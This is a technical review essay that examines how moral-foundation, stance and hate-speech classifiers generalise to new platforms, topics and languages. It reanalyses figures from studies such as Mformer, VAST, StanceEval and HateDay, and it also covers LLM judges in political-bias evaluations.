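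Authority may be no more platform-specific than the other labels, although Naranbat and colleagues also single it out as the one that the models classify least consistently across platforms. The rows of their table are probably out of order. Their measure is the larger of two gaps between the platforms, in recall and in false positive rate, and they report 0.41 for authority with BERT. The gap in recall is only 0.22, so the gap in false positive rate would have to be 0.41. Given the model's precision and recall, that would require more than half of the tweets to express authority. The recall gaps for authority and care also match the values printed for loyalty and non-moral.

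### Three more favourable results

Nguyen and colleagues built Mformer by fine-tuning five copies of RoBERTa, one for each moral foundation, on the Twitter and Reddit corpora combined with 34,262 sentences from news articles. They tested it, without further training, on four other datasets: debate arguments, short social rules written by crowdworkers, similar rules about chatbots' replies, and vignettes psychologists wrote to illustrate violations of each foundation. Mformer beat dictionaries of moral words in nearly every test, often by a wide margin.

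A second approach requires no training. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, to judge all the foundations in a single request, whereas earlier work had asked about one at a time. On Reddit, the combined prompt raised F1 for authority from 0.21 to 0.43 and for sanctity from 0.14 to 0.38. They found a similar improvement when they asked about each foundation separately but included the model's answers on the other four, so using the relationships between labels seems to improve the model's judgments.

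The third system is CHARM, which Fu and Rizoiu built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it on 30% of Mformer's data and on a smaller set of tweets in which annotators had marked hate speech and the words that justified each moral label. CHARM also takes as input scores from a dictionary based on a rival theory, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Removing those scores lowered F1 on the debate arguments from 0.54 to 0.43.

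Fu and Rizoiu compare these systems with MoralBERT, an older classifier that they list as trained on the Twitter corpus alone. Each cell gives AUROC, then F1:

| Test data | MoralBERT | Mformer | MoVa | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.87 / 0.72 |
| Reddit | 0.79 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.48 | 0.91 / 0.72 |
| News | 0.61 / 0.33 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.37 | 0.83 / 0.55 |
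| Debate arguments | 0.77 / 0.47 | 0.86 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.54 |
| Social rules | 0.70 / 0.37 | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.46 |
| Chatbot rules | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.73 / 0.50 |
| Vignettes | 0.80 / 0.32 | 0.81 / 0.52 | 0.96 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.67 |

Mformer and CHARM were trained on the first three sources, so only the last four rows test them on new material. MoVa, which was not trained on those sources, is clearly worse than Mformer on Twitter and Reddit, but its AUROC is as good or better on the four new datasets.

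Fine-tuning the same GPT model gave mixed results. With 50 or 300 examples, the fine-tuned model often did worse on new material than the model with the prompt alone. With 30,000, it beat Mformer in 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and foundation, but the prompted model without fine-tuning was still the best of the methods compared in 12 of the 20. The results on the vignettes are somewhat suspect, because psychologists published the vignettes in 2015 and the model may have seen them, including their labels, during pretraining.

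### Metric, threshold and label noise

MoralBERT's results on Reddit best help reconcile these findings. Like the model that found 4% of the care on Reddit, it was trained only on Twitter, yet its AUROC is 0.79 on Reddit, slightly higher than on Twitter. It evidently still ranks texts well on the new platform. With thresholds tuned on validation data, its F1 is 0.49, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for the four foundations in Naranbat and colleagues' test. The comparison is loose because the two teams also combined the labels differently, but Twitter models very probably learn something about moral language that applies to Reddit.

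CHARM shows the same split between ranking and F1. Its AUROC is 0.87 on both tweets and debate arguments, but its F1 falls from 0.72 on the tweets to 0.54 on the arguments. Fu and Rizoiu chose each threshold on a validation set and applied it unchanged to the test data, and they attribute such drops to the threshold. But F1 also depends on prevalence, and on average a foundation appears in 33% of the tweets (by the one-annotator rule) and 20% of the arguments. If the scores of positive and negative texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.87 allows a best F1 of about 0.71 at 33% prevalence and 0.62 at 20%, so about half of the 18-point drop would occur even with the best possible threshold. The other half could come from a misplaced threshold, but there are only 320 arguments, and in a separate check F1 varied by about 0.08 from one part of the dataset to another.

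In several applications of Mformer, Nguyen and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 20% of texts as containing a foundation instead of using a fixed score threshold. This works if the scores all drift up or down together. However, it assumes in advance how common a foundation is, so it couldn't be used to show that one forum discusses loyalty more than another.

Some of Fu and Rizoiu's own results seem to contradict the claim that ranking is stable. When they left the Twitter corpus out of training, AUROC on Twitter fell to 0.55, close to guessing. Leaving out Reddit gave 0.55 on Reddit, and leaving out news gave 0.52 on news. These results look more like a training problem than a failure to generalise, because leaving out Reddit also lowered AUROC on Twitter, from 0.87 to 0.66, although the tweets were still in the training set. The final stage of training uses only the smaller annotated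 set of tweets, and the reduced models improved on that set while getting worse nearly everywhere else. The problem would have been hard to spot from F1 alone. The model with an AUROC of 0.55 on Twitter had an F1 of 0.51, and flagging every tweet would give about 0.49.

For the social rules and the chatbot rules, even AUROC is mediocre, and Nguyen and colleagues blame the labels. One rule in the data begins "People should temper honesty with compassion", but the annotators did not label it care. It is possible to work out how much noise this explanation needs. Suppose that a share *a* of the texts labelled positive really express the foundation, and so does a share *b* of the texts labelled negative. If the errors are otherwise random, a classifier that ranked texts perfectly by the truth would have an AUROC of

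½ + (a − b)/2.

A perfect classifier would score only 0.75 if a − b were 0.5. That could mean that 30% of the positive labels are wrong and that 20% of the texts labelled negative should be positive. This is a lot of noise, but it is not implausible for crowdworkers labelling sentences of about eight words. On the same labels, MoVa scores 0.76 and Mformer scores 0.70. Noise can't explain that difference, so part of Mformer's shortfall must come from Mformer itself.

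New human labels avoid some of these problems. Fu and Rizoiu had three annotators label 100 tweets about COVID-19 without seeing CHARM's predictions. CHARM had an AUROC of 0.84 against the annotators' majority vote, which is encouraging for a new topic. But the sample was small, and Fu and Rizoiu had selected the tweets to cover different predictions by CHARM, so the AUROC might differ on ordinary tweets about the pandemic.

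### Different situations under one label

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that the problem has a deeper cause than thresholds or noise. A language model learns to represent texts as similar when they use words in similar ways, but a moral label can cover texts that have almost nothing in common on the surface. In one of their datasets, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both come under authority. To learn such a label, a classifier has to group texts that its pretraining taught it to represent as very different. It may then classify a new situation correctly only if it has seen a similar one. Liu and colleagues call this the pragmatic dilemma.

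Their evidence is a comparison with sentiment analysis, where words like "wonderful" and "dull" reveal the label in almost any context. They fine-tuned BERT on 7,500 examples of each task. Its accuracy on the moral rules reached nearly 100% in training but stayed much lower on held-out examples. When they then increased the training set in steps from 1,000 to 210,000 examples, accuracy on sentiment kept rising towards 100%, but it barely improved on one moral dataset and did not improve on the other.

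The argument is a good explanation of why a small encoder needs so many varied examples, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. Its two datasets are the sources of the social rules and chatbot rules above, whose labels are questionable. A model can memorise wrong labels in training, which would also make held-out accuracy level off. MoVa's AUROC of 0.96 on the vignettes is also evidence against a general limit on language models, because those vignettes put very different situations under one label by design (one for fairness has a politician spending taxes on his own house). Even allowing for some memorisation of the vignettes, larger models seem to represent more of what such situations have in common.

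If so, a probe on a model's internal states might transfer better than a classifier that relies on words. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tested this on a simpler label, whether a moral question appeals to a rule or to consequences. The training questions came from templates, such as "Given the social rule that..." and "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved...". Shi also wrote 32 new questions with none of the template phrasing. The accuracies were:

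| Classifier | Questions from the templates | 32 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Activation probe (Qwen2.5-7B) | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Hand-written keyword list | 0.879 | 0.750 |

The word-based classifiers fell from perfect accuracy to chance, so they had learned only the templates. The probe did better, scoring 0.594, but that is 19 correct answers out of 32, and random guessing would do at least that well almost one time in five. The keyword list, which had no training, scored higher than the probe. When Shi left out each of four data sources in turn, the probe scored at least 0.90 on three and 0.517 on the fourth, where both kinds of question opened with nearly the same words. The probe apparently relied on wording too. The label describes how someone asks a question, not which moral foundation is at stake, so the result is only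 indirect evidence about moral classifiers. It still casts doubt on whether reading internal states is enough to remove shortcuts.

### Domain-adversarial training

A more direct remedy is to train a classifier to ignore where a text came from. Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, applied this to moral labels with a method called domain-adversarial training. Two classifiers work from BERT's representation of each text. One predicts the moral labels, and the other predicts which dataset the text belongs to. When the second classifier's error signal travels back to BERT, the method reverses its sign, so BERT learns representations that make the datasets hard to tell apart. The total loss is

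L = L_moral − λ₁ L_dataset + λ₂ L_reconstruction + λ₃ L_transformation,

where the λs set the weight of each part. The last two terms keep the representations close to BERT's original ones, because otherwise BERT could confuse the second classifier by discarding most of the text's content. L_moral also gives more weight to positive examples of rare labels. Each training batch includes unlabelled texts from the new domain, so the method requires posts from the new platform but no annotation of them.

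Guo and colleagues tested the method on the Twitter corpus, news articles, tweets about COVID-19 and tweets by members of Congress. They report that it beat earlier methods on many datasets that contributed no labels to training. The method needs only unlabelled text from a new dataset, but this limits what it can recover. If the representations of two datasets become indistinguishable, a classifier that sees only those representations must flag the same share of texts in both. Nguyen and colleagues found that 40.6% of tweets and 26.5% of Reddit comments express care, so the error rates on the two would have to add up to at least 14 percentage points. Guo and colleagues partly address this limit by also giving the moral classifier a code for the dataset, which lets it flag different shares in different datasets. Without labels from the new platform, though, it cannot learn the right share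 there.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer to train an ordinary model on varied datasets. This needs no dataset codes or extra λs to tune, and it makes adding another source later easier. Neither approach can reconcile labels that mean different things across datasets. If "care" includes condemnations of cruelty in one corpus but not in another, someone has to merge the categories or relabel the texts before training.

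## Stance classifiers on new topics

Stance labels need less reconciling across datasets than moral labels, because "for" and "against" mean much the same everywhere, but the evidence for a stance changes with the target. Reuver, Verberne and colleagues (2021), in *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, give the example of the argument that innocent people will die, which supports gun control but counts against abortion and the death penalty. A classifier that learned from the gun debate to treat talk of deaths as support would mislabel this argument as support for abortion and the death penalty.

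Sentiment is also a poor guide to stance. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (Jamadi Khiabani and Zubiaga, 2024) gives the example "I'm glad that Donald Trump lost the election", which is positive in sentiment but against Trump. Allaway and McKeown found more positive than negative words in 80% of the test comments that favoured a topic, but more negative than positive words in only 41% of those that opposed one.

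Classifiers still rely on sentiment. Allaway and McKeown replaced words in a comment with near-synonyms of the opposite tone until the comment's overall tone flipped. BERT's F1 on comments against a topic rose from 0.76 to 0.80 when the changes made them sound more negative, and fell from 0.75 to 0.71 when the changes made them sound more positive.

### Cross-target, few-shot and zero-shot tests

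In the simplest test of a stance classifier, the training and test texts concern the same target. A cross-target test uses a target that is absent from the training data, usually one related to a training target. For example, a classifier trained on tweets about feminism might be tested on tweets about abortion. Allaway and McKeown objected that this requires knowing in advance how the topics are related, and they defined two broader tests. Both cover a large number of topics, with very few training examples for each topic in few-shot stance detection and none in zero-shot stance detection.

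The meaning of "zero-shot" varies. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) uses it for any unseen target, but when applied to large language models it often means only that the prompt contains no labelled examples.

Allaway and McKeown built the VAST (Varied Stance Topics) dataset for the zero-shot test. It pairs reader comments from the New York Times with 5,634 topics, most of which have only one example. The topics range from "charter schools" to "a Palestinian state", and many are rewordings of each other, such as "guns on campus" and "firearms on campus". The test set contains 600 topics that never occur in training, and only 16% of those are worded much like a training topic.

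BERT scored an average F1 of 0.66 on the 600 new topics and 0.65 on topics with a few training examples, so a handful of examples per topic made no difference. The average is flattering, though. The table shows BERT's F1 on the new topics when it encodes the comment and the topic separately and when it processes them together (the neutral column follows from the other three):

| | For | Against | Neutral | Average |
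|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and topic separately | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Comment and topic together | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The neutral comments in VAST are mostly off topic, so the better model must be very good at identifying off-topic comments and much worse at distinguishing support from opposition. The hardest cases were comments that support one topic and oppose another. Allaway and McKeown's own model, which compares each new topic with clusters of similar training topics, correctly classified 55% of these comments and 73% of the other examples.

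### One topic left out at a time

An average over hundreds of topics doesn't show which topics a classifier handles badly. Reuver and colleagues looked at individual topics by repeating an earlier study on eight controversial subjects. Experts and crowdworkers had labelled 25,492 sentences from 400 web texts as an argument for the topic, against it, or no argument. The researchers trained BERT on seven topics and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for every topic with ten random starting points.

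BERT's base version reproduced the earlier study's result, with an average F1 of 0.617 compared with 0.613. The larger version was less stable. In five of its ten runs, it failed on one topic by giving nearly every sentence the most common label, "no argument". In the other five, its average F1 was 0.636.

For comparison they also trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that here used only weighted word counts. The F1 scores on each held-out topic were:

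| Held-out topic | BERT (base) | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| School uniforms | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Minimum wage | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Death penalty | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Abortion | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gun control | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Reuver and colleagues attribute BERT's large average advantage over the older model to one topic, marijuana legalisation. That seems too strong, since BERT still leads by about 7 points on average across the other seven topics. On gun control, however, BERT does almost no better than the older model.

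Stance detection was worse than the topic scores suggest. F1 for "no argument" was close to 0.80 on every topic, but F1 for the two stances fell below 0.50 on some of the hardest topics. On abortion, BERT labelled 44% of the arguments in favour as arguments against, and only 33% correctly. On the minimum wage, it got 60% right and wasn't especially prone to swapping the two sides. The amount of training data didn't explain the pattern.

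The errors suggest that BERT lacked background knowledge. One sentence described 87 people freed from death row after courts found them innocent, and BERT tended to classify it as support for the death penalty. BERT also did not connect the Second Amendment with opposition to gun control. Some of the variation may also come from the labels. Crowdworkers and experts agreed least about the death penalty and most about school uniforms, so no classifier could be expected to do equally well on both.

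In the same study, a baseline word-count model scored 0.46 on abortion after training on about 15,500 sentences from the other seven topics, but 0.60 after training on only about 2,800 sentences on abortion. BERT trained without abortion data reached 0.53, so training on the right topic also helped more than BERT's pretraining.

Reuver and colleagues concluded that stance detection depends on topic and that the claim that BERT succeeds on new topics "needs an asterisk". They suspect that BERT relies more on the vocabulary of particular debates than on the general language of argument. Their direct evidence comes from the word-count model, which, when trained on abortion alone, relied on words like "reproductive" and "conception", few of which were among the words that separated the two sides across all topics. BERT might work differently, although its errors fit the same explanation.

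### Which modelling choices help

Same-side classification might help if training on the labels "for" and "against" leads a model to learn topic vocabulary. In this task, the model gets two texts on one topic and predicts only whether they take the same side. Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024) tested this idea and two others in *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection*, and registered their hypotheses before running the experiments.

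They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100 examples from each of seven English datasets. One choice was whether the model processes two texts together (a cross-encoder) or encodes each one separately (a bi-encoder). Another was whether to train it first on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The results were:

| Hypothesis | Result |
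|---|---|
| Same-side labels transfer better to new topics than for/against labels | No difference on datasets with two labels (F1 of 0.54 and 0.55) |
| The number of training topics does not affect the score | No relationship found |
| On the same-side task, bi-encoders vary less between familiar and new topics | True without inference training, false with it |
| Cross-encoders score higher | True for same-side labels (0.54 against 0.49), little difference for for/against |
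| Inference training raises the score | True on average (0.50 against 0.47), but not on every dataset |

Combining same-side labels, a cross-encoder and inference training worked best, with an average F1 of 0.62 on new topics in the two-label datasets. Without inference training, the same model scored 0.54, little better than random guessing. Inference training barely improved a cross-encoder with for/against labels.

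Reuver and colleagues count the hypothesis about bi-encoders as confirmed, but one of the figures they compare seems to come from a model with inference training and the others from models without it. In their table of averages, the gap between familiar and new topics without inference training is 2 points for bi-encoders and 7 for cross-encoders. With inference training, it is 10 points for bi-encoders and 5 for cross-encoders. The familiar and new topics also come from different datasets, so even comparing models with the same training doesn't isolate the effect of topic.

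The choice of dataset mattered more than any choice of model. With identical settings, F1 ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. The two best datasets consist largely of texts from debating websites about full proposals, such as whether the European Union should adopt a single working language. The weaker ones include a collection of mixed web pages with one-word topics like "abortion". Clearly worded targets may explain much of the difference, but this is only a guess because the datasets differ in many other ways. The two best datasets also had the most training topics, 21 and 80, of the five used to test transfer to new topics, so the null result on the number of topics is also weak evidence.

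Same-side classification can group texts by side, but it can't identify which group supports a new law unless someone supplies at least one text whose stance is known.

### Higher scores on unrelated targets

One would expect a classifier to do best on new targets that resemble its old ones. The results of a recent competition seem to contradict this. Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026), in *StanceEval 2026*, gave teams 4,121 Arabic tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, digital transformation and women's empowerment. One track tested systems on women driving, which is closely related to women's empowerment. The other tested them on electric cars and on a school year of three terms, and its training set left out women's empowerment. The shares of each label in the test data were:

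| Target | Tweets | For | Against | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women driving (related) | 352 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Electric cars (unrelated) | 332 | 44% | 35% | 21% |
| Three-term school year (unrelated) | 312 | 23% | 70% | 7% |

The ranking used the average of the F1 scores for the "for" and "against" classes. The best system scored 0.90 on women driving and 0.94 on the unrelated targets. The averages over all ranked teams were 0.79 and 0.86, respectively.

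Albalawi and colleagues offer class balance as one explanation. Seven in ten tweets about the school year opposed it, often bluntly. Opinion on women driving was evenly split, and people expressed it through sarcasm, religious argument and conditional support. Few tweets about the school year were neutral, so there were fewer chances to mistake a neutral tweet for an opinion. Albalawi and colleagues stress that they can't confirm any of these causes from their data.

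The shares alone cannot produce the gap. With the shares above, a classifier that correctly labels 85% of the tweets in each class and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels would score 0.88 on women driving and 0.87 on the two unrelated targets combined. Neutral tweets are also more common in the unrelated track as a whole, because of the tweets about electric cars. If class balance matters, it must be because one-sided debates contain plainer language.

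Even that explanation has a problem. Albalawi and colleagues mention two of their baseline models that also scored higher on the unrelated targets, but six of the ten scored lower. Three of the ten were general language models prompted without examples, so differences in training data can't have affected them:

| Model | Women driving | Unrelated targets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
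| JAIS (70B) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.67 | 0.66 |

If the tweets on unrelated targets were simply easier, these models should have done clearly better on them. Some of the reversal probably comes from the competing teams' methods. For instance, the team in fourth place on the unrelated targets adjusted its answers to match the published totals for each class, which nobody would have in real use.

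The ranking also hides how poorly the top two systems recognised neutral tweets about women driving. Their F1 for these tweets, calculated from the other published scores, was only 0.20 and 0.27, compared with about 0.75 on the unrelated targets. These figures are rough because there were only 34 such tweets. But the official score rewards systems for choosing a side when in doubt, and Albalawi and colleagues report that many systems assigned a stance to news headlines and factual reports. A monitor that did the same would often mistake neutral text for partisan text.

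A difference of a few points between two topics is weak evidence of how well a classifier transfers, because the scores also depend on the class shares, how bluntly people debate each topic, and the metric. It is much safer to compare two systems on the same target, or to compare a system with a version trained on that target. One team in the competition found that validating on familiar targets substantially overestimated its score on women driving, and that holding out a whole target gave a more reliable estimate for unrelated targets.

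### Does knowledge of the debate explain the gains?

Large language models have nevertheless improved results on unseen targets. In a 2016 competition on English tweets (described by Jamadi Khiabani and Zubiaga), the best system scored 0.56 on Donald Trump, a target without labelled training data. The runner-up on StanceEval's unrelated targets scored 0.94 by prompting a current model without labelled examples. The team gave the model a short Arabic description of each target and had some of its answers reviewed. The two competitions differ in language and subject, but the gap is large, and the leading teams in both StanceEval tracks relied mainly on large language models.

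One plausible reason is that these models were trained on text from the debates. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes them as inferring stance by comparing a text with what they learned in pretraining. A model trained on thousands of arguments about guns can identify which side invokes the Second Amendment, which BERT got wrong.

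The evidence for this is mixed. Two of the four best teams on the unrelated targets supplied a description of each target, and the 2024 preregistered study cites earlier work in which added background knowledge raised F1 on unseen topics by up to 0.12. But women driving in Saudi Arabia was not the easiest target for current models, even though it made headlines around the world for years and the country's school terms did not. This is only weak evidence that fame isn't decisive, because there were just three targets and their language differed so much. Newer models may also have gained because they handle dialect and sarcasm better.

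A model may classify stances well on a topic because it has read about the debate or because it has seen the test data. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that exposure to related material can raise benchmark scores without generalisation, and that this is hardest to check for closed models. VAST has been public since 2020, so a current model may have trained on its labels. The StanceEval test labels date from 2026, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for scores on that test.

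*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a model memorised a dataset in training. The researchers put examples from the dataset into the prompt and measure the model's confidence on further examples. Confidence usually rises if the dataset is new to the model, but it may fall if the model memorised it. They found strong evidence of memorisation in open-weight models, though not specifically of stance data. To test a model's knowledge of the debates themselves, researchers could use policies announced after its training, or invented ones, and compare its answers with and without a description of the dispute.

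Background knowledge could also mislead a classifier. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) investigates whether models use stereotypes to label stance. Its prompt allows only "favor" or "against", so the model has to guess when a text doesn't indicate which applies.

### Grading political even-handedness

AI developers now use language models for a harder version of this task. An LLM judge decides whether another model treats opposing political positions alike, rather than labelling one comment, and does so across a hundred or more topics without training on each.

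OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for personal political opinions, one-sided coverage, language that amplifies the user's slant, dismissal of the user's view, and unjustified refusals. OpenAI refined the grader using reference answers written to its own standard, which still scored above zero. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Applying the method to a sample of real traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias.

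For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request from a Democratic and one from a Republican perspective on health care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each model's two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It rated 97% of pairs as even-handed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for itself, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

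Because one of Anthropic's models was grading its own answers, Anthropic repeated part of the test with other judges. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human raters in a similar exercise. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two judges who each approved 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. The models' consistency could also come from shared blind spots.

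The judges differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes approved a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. The judges disagree about what even-handedness means, so more data would not settle it. Another check would be to ask the public. Political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

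Both companies cover many topics, but their headline scores average across them. Anthropic's test has nine pairs per topic and weights all pairs equally, so a model could fail every pair on seven topics and still score 95%. Given how much BERT's accuracy varied between cloning and gun control, it would help to know how well the judge agrees with people on each topic. OpenAI does break its results down by type of bias and by the slant of the question, and found that charged liberal questions made its models more biased than charged conservative ones did.

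Checks across languages are more limited. OpenAI started with American English and reported that early results showed the same types of bias across regions, but it gave no figures. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the 2025 evaluation and adds no results by language. Anthropic acknowledged that its test focused on American politics and did not assess other countries.

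Anthropic has kept running the test on new models. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and mentions a broader review with three outside organisations. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic puts that model within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and warns that routine updates to the evaluation have shifted the scores of older models. Differences of a point or two between reports therefore mean little. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6 introduced multilingual tests, but they compare the accuracy of the model's answers in English and in low-resource languages. An accurate model could still argue one side of a Brazilian or Indian dispute better than the other, and a judge checked mainly on American politics might not detect the difference.

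## Toxicity classifiers on ordinary online text

The companies' tests of even-handedness use prompts that their own researchers wrote. A toxicity classifier on a live platform instead receives everything people post. Very little of that is toxic, while published test sets usually contain a much higher share of toxic text.

### How researchers find enough toxic posts

Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, labelled a random sample of about 30,000 Nigerian tweets and found that only 0.16% were hateful. At that rate, finding 1,000 hateful tweets would require reading hundreds of thousands, so dataset builders search for words they associate with abuse. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) distinguishes biased sampling, which collects posts that match the search, from boosted random sampling, which adds likely abuse to a random sample. All three datasets it compared had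 far more abuse than social media in general, though the excess was smaller with boosted random sampling.

For one of their training samples, Tonneau and colleagues searched for 89 words associated with hate and 45 names of groups often targeted by it. A third of the resulting 1,607 tweets were hateful, about 200 times the natural rate. The sample also overrepresented hate that contained the search words, which appeared in more than 92% of its hateful tweets, compared with about 6% of those in the random sample (a figure based on fewer than 50 tweets).

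A test set drawn from such data inflates precision because hateful posts are common in it. It probably inflates recall too, because its hateful posts share their vocabulary with those in the training data.

The NaijaHate team used a classifier to find more varied training data. They trained a model on the keyword sample, ran it on 100 million tweets, labelled 100 of the high-scoring ones and added those to the training data. Repeating this for 25 rounds added about 2,400 tweets. A quarter of these were hateful, and 72.5% of the hateful ones contained no search word. Training on the added tweets improved results on random tweets. Collecting more of the same kind of data may help much less. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) reports that more than half of a popular Wikipedia dataset could be removed without reducing accuracy on that dataset or on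 others.

### HateDay

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the inflation across languages. They started with all 375 million tweets from a 24-hour period beginning on 21 September 2022, dropped the retweets, and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages. They drew another 20,000 for each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter, using the locations in users' profiles to identify the country. The resulting dataset, HateDay, has 240,000 tweets.

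Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. A hateful tweet attacks a person or group for a characteristic such as religion, gender or, in this dataset, political affiliation. An offensive tweet contains insults or swearing but no such attack. The annotators practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the main task, all three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, a high rate partly because most tweets are plainly neutral.

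The share of tweets that were hateful averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones everywhere, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language or country, along with Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than its toxicity score is. They also prompted two eight-billion-parameter language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, without giving them examples. They measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking scores about the share of positives in the data.

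Averaged over models, languages and countries, the result was 87.2% on HateCheck, a suite of short test cases for known difficulties, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on HateDay. The average precision by language, in per cent, was:

| Language | Perspective, academic sets | Perspective, HateDay | Best open classifier, academic sets | Best open classifier, HateDay | Llama / Aya, HateDay |
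|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 37.7 ± 6.0 | 35.7 | 16.0 | 7.3 / 5.3 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 34.1 ± 6.2 | 54.9 | 11.6 | 7.2 / 7.6 |
| German | 53.6 | 18.8 ± 4.4 | 64.3 | 19.3 | 5.8 / 5.9 |
| Portuguese | 30.9 | 14.5 ± 6.9 | 18.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 / 2.2 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | 11.1 ± 5.9 | 90.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 / 2.6 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 10.2 ± 5.6 | 25.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 / 2.0 |
| English | 52.9 or 58.9 | 10.1 ± 3.5 | 38.2 | 9.0 | 4.6 / 3.5 |
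| Turkish (not supported by Perspective) | 31.4 | 6.5 ± 3.8 | 32.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 / 4.5 |

(The paper prints two values for Perspective on the English academic sets.)

The Indonesian classifier's score fell the most, from 90.2% to 3.5%, and the classifier may well have been trained on some of the academic data. Perspective's two French scores were 40.1% and 37.7%, but the 37.7% is the better result. Fewer than 2% of the French tweets were hateful, so 37.7% is much further above the score of a random ranking than 40.1% would be on a dataset with a high proportion of hate. The best classifier did not exceed 50% on both precision and recall for any language or country sample.

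Researchers have labelled about 590,000 English posts for hate and only 18,000 French ones, yet classifiers did no better on English than on Arabic. Across the 12 samples, performance had no significant relationship with the amount of labelled data, but it did correlate (r = 0.76) with how closely the targets of hate in academic datasets matched those on Twitter. The main mismatch was in political hate, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in German and which the classifiers missed disproportionately often. Twelve samples are few for a correlation, and some contain very few hateful tweets (31 for Kenya), but mismatched targets explain the English result better than a shortage of data does.

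### Rarity and offensive language

Newer figures for the same day help separate the effect of hateful tweets being rare from the effect of the classifiers' mistakes. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) enlarged the dataset to 540,000 tweets and applied Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, which doesn't cover attacks on political groups. In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets (0.29%) were hateful.

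The best classifier for each language ranked hateful tweets fairly well, with about half of them among the 3.2% of tweets it scored highest. If a platform flagged that top 3.2% in an average sample of 30,000 tweets, 88 of them hateful, it would flag 960 tweets, of which 44 would be hateful. The precision would be 4.6%, even though the false positive rate would be only 3.1%. On a test set with equal numbers of hateful tweets and random harmless ones, the same classifier and threshold would have a precision of 94%, entirely because hateful tweets are much rarer in the average sample.

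Confusion between hateful and offensive tweets also lowers precision. On average, offensive tweets made up 38% of the top 0.5% by score. Removing all of them would raise precision within that group by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6. A precision of 20% would rise to 32%, but most flags would still be wrong.

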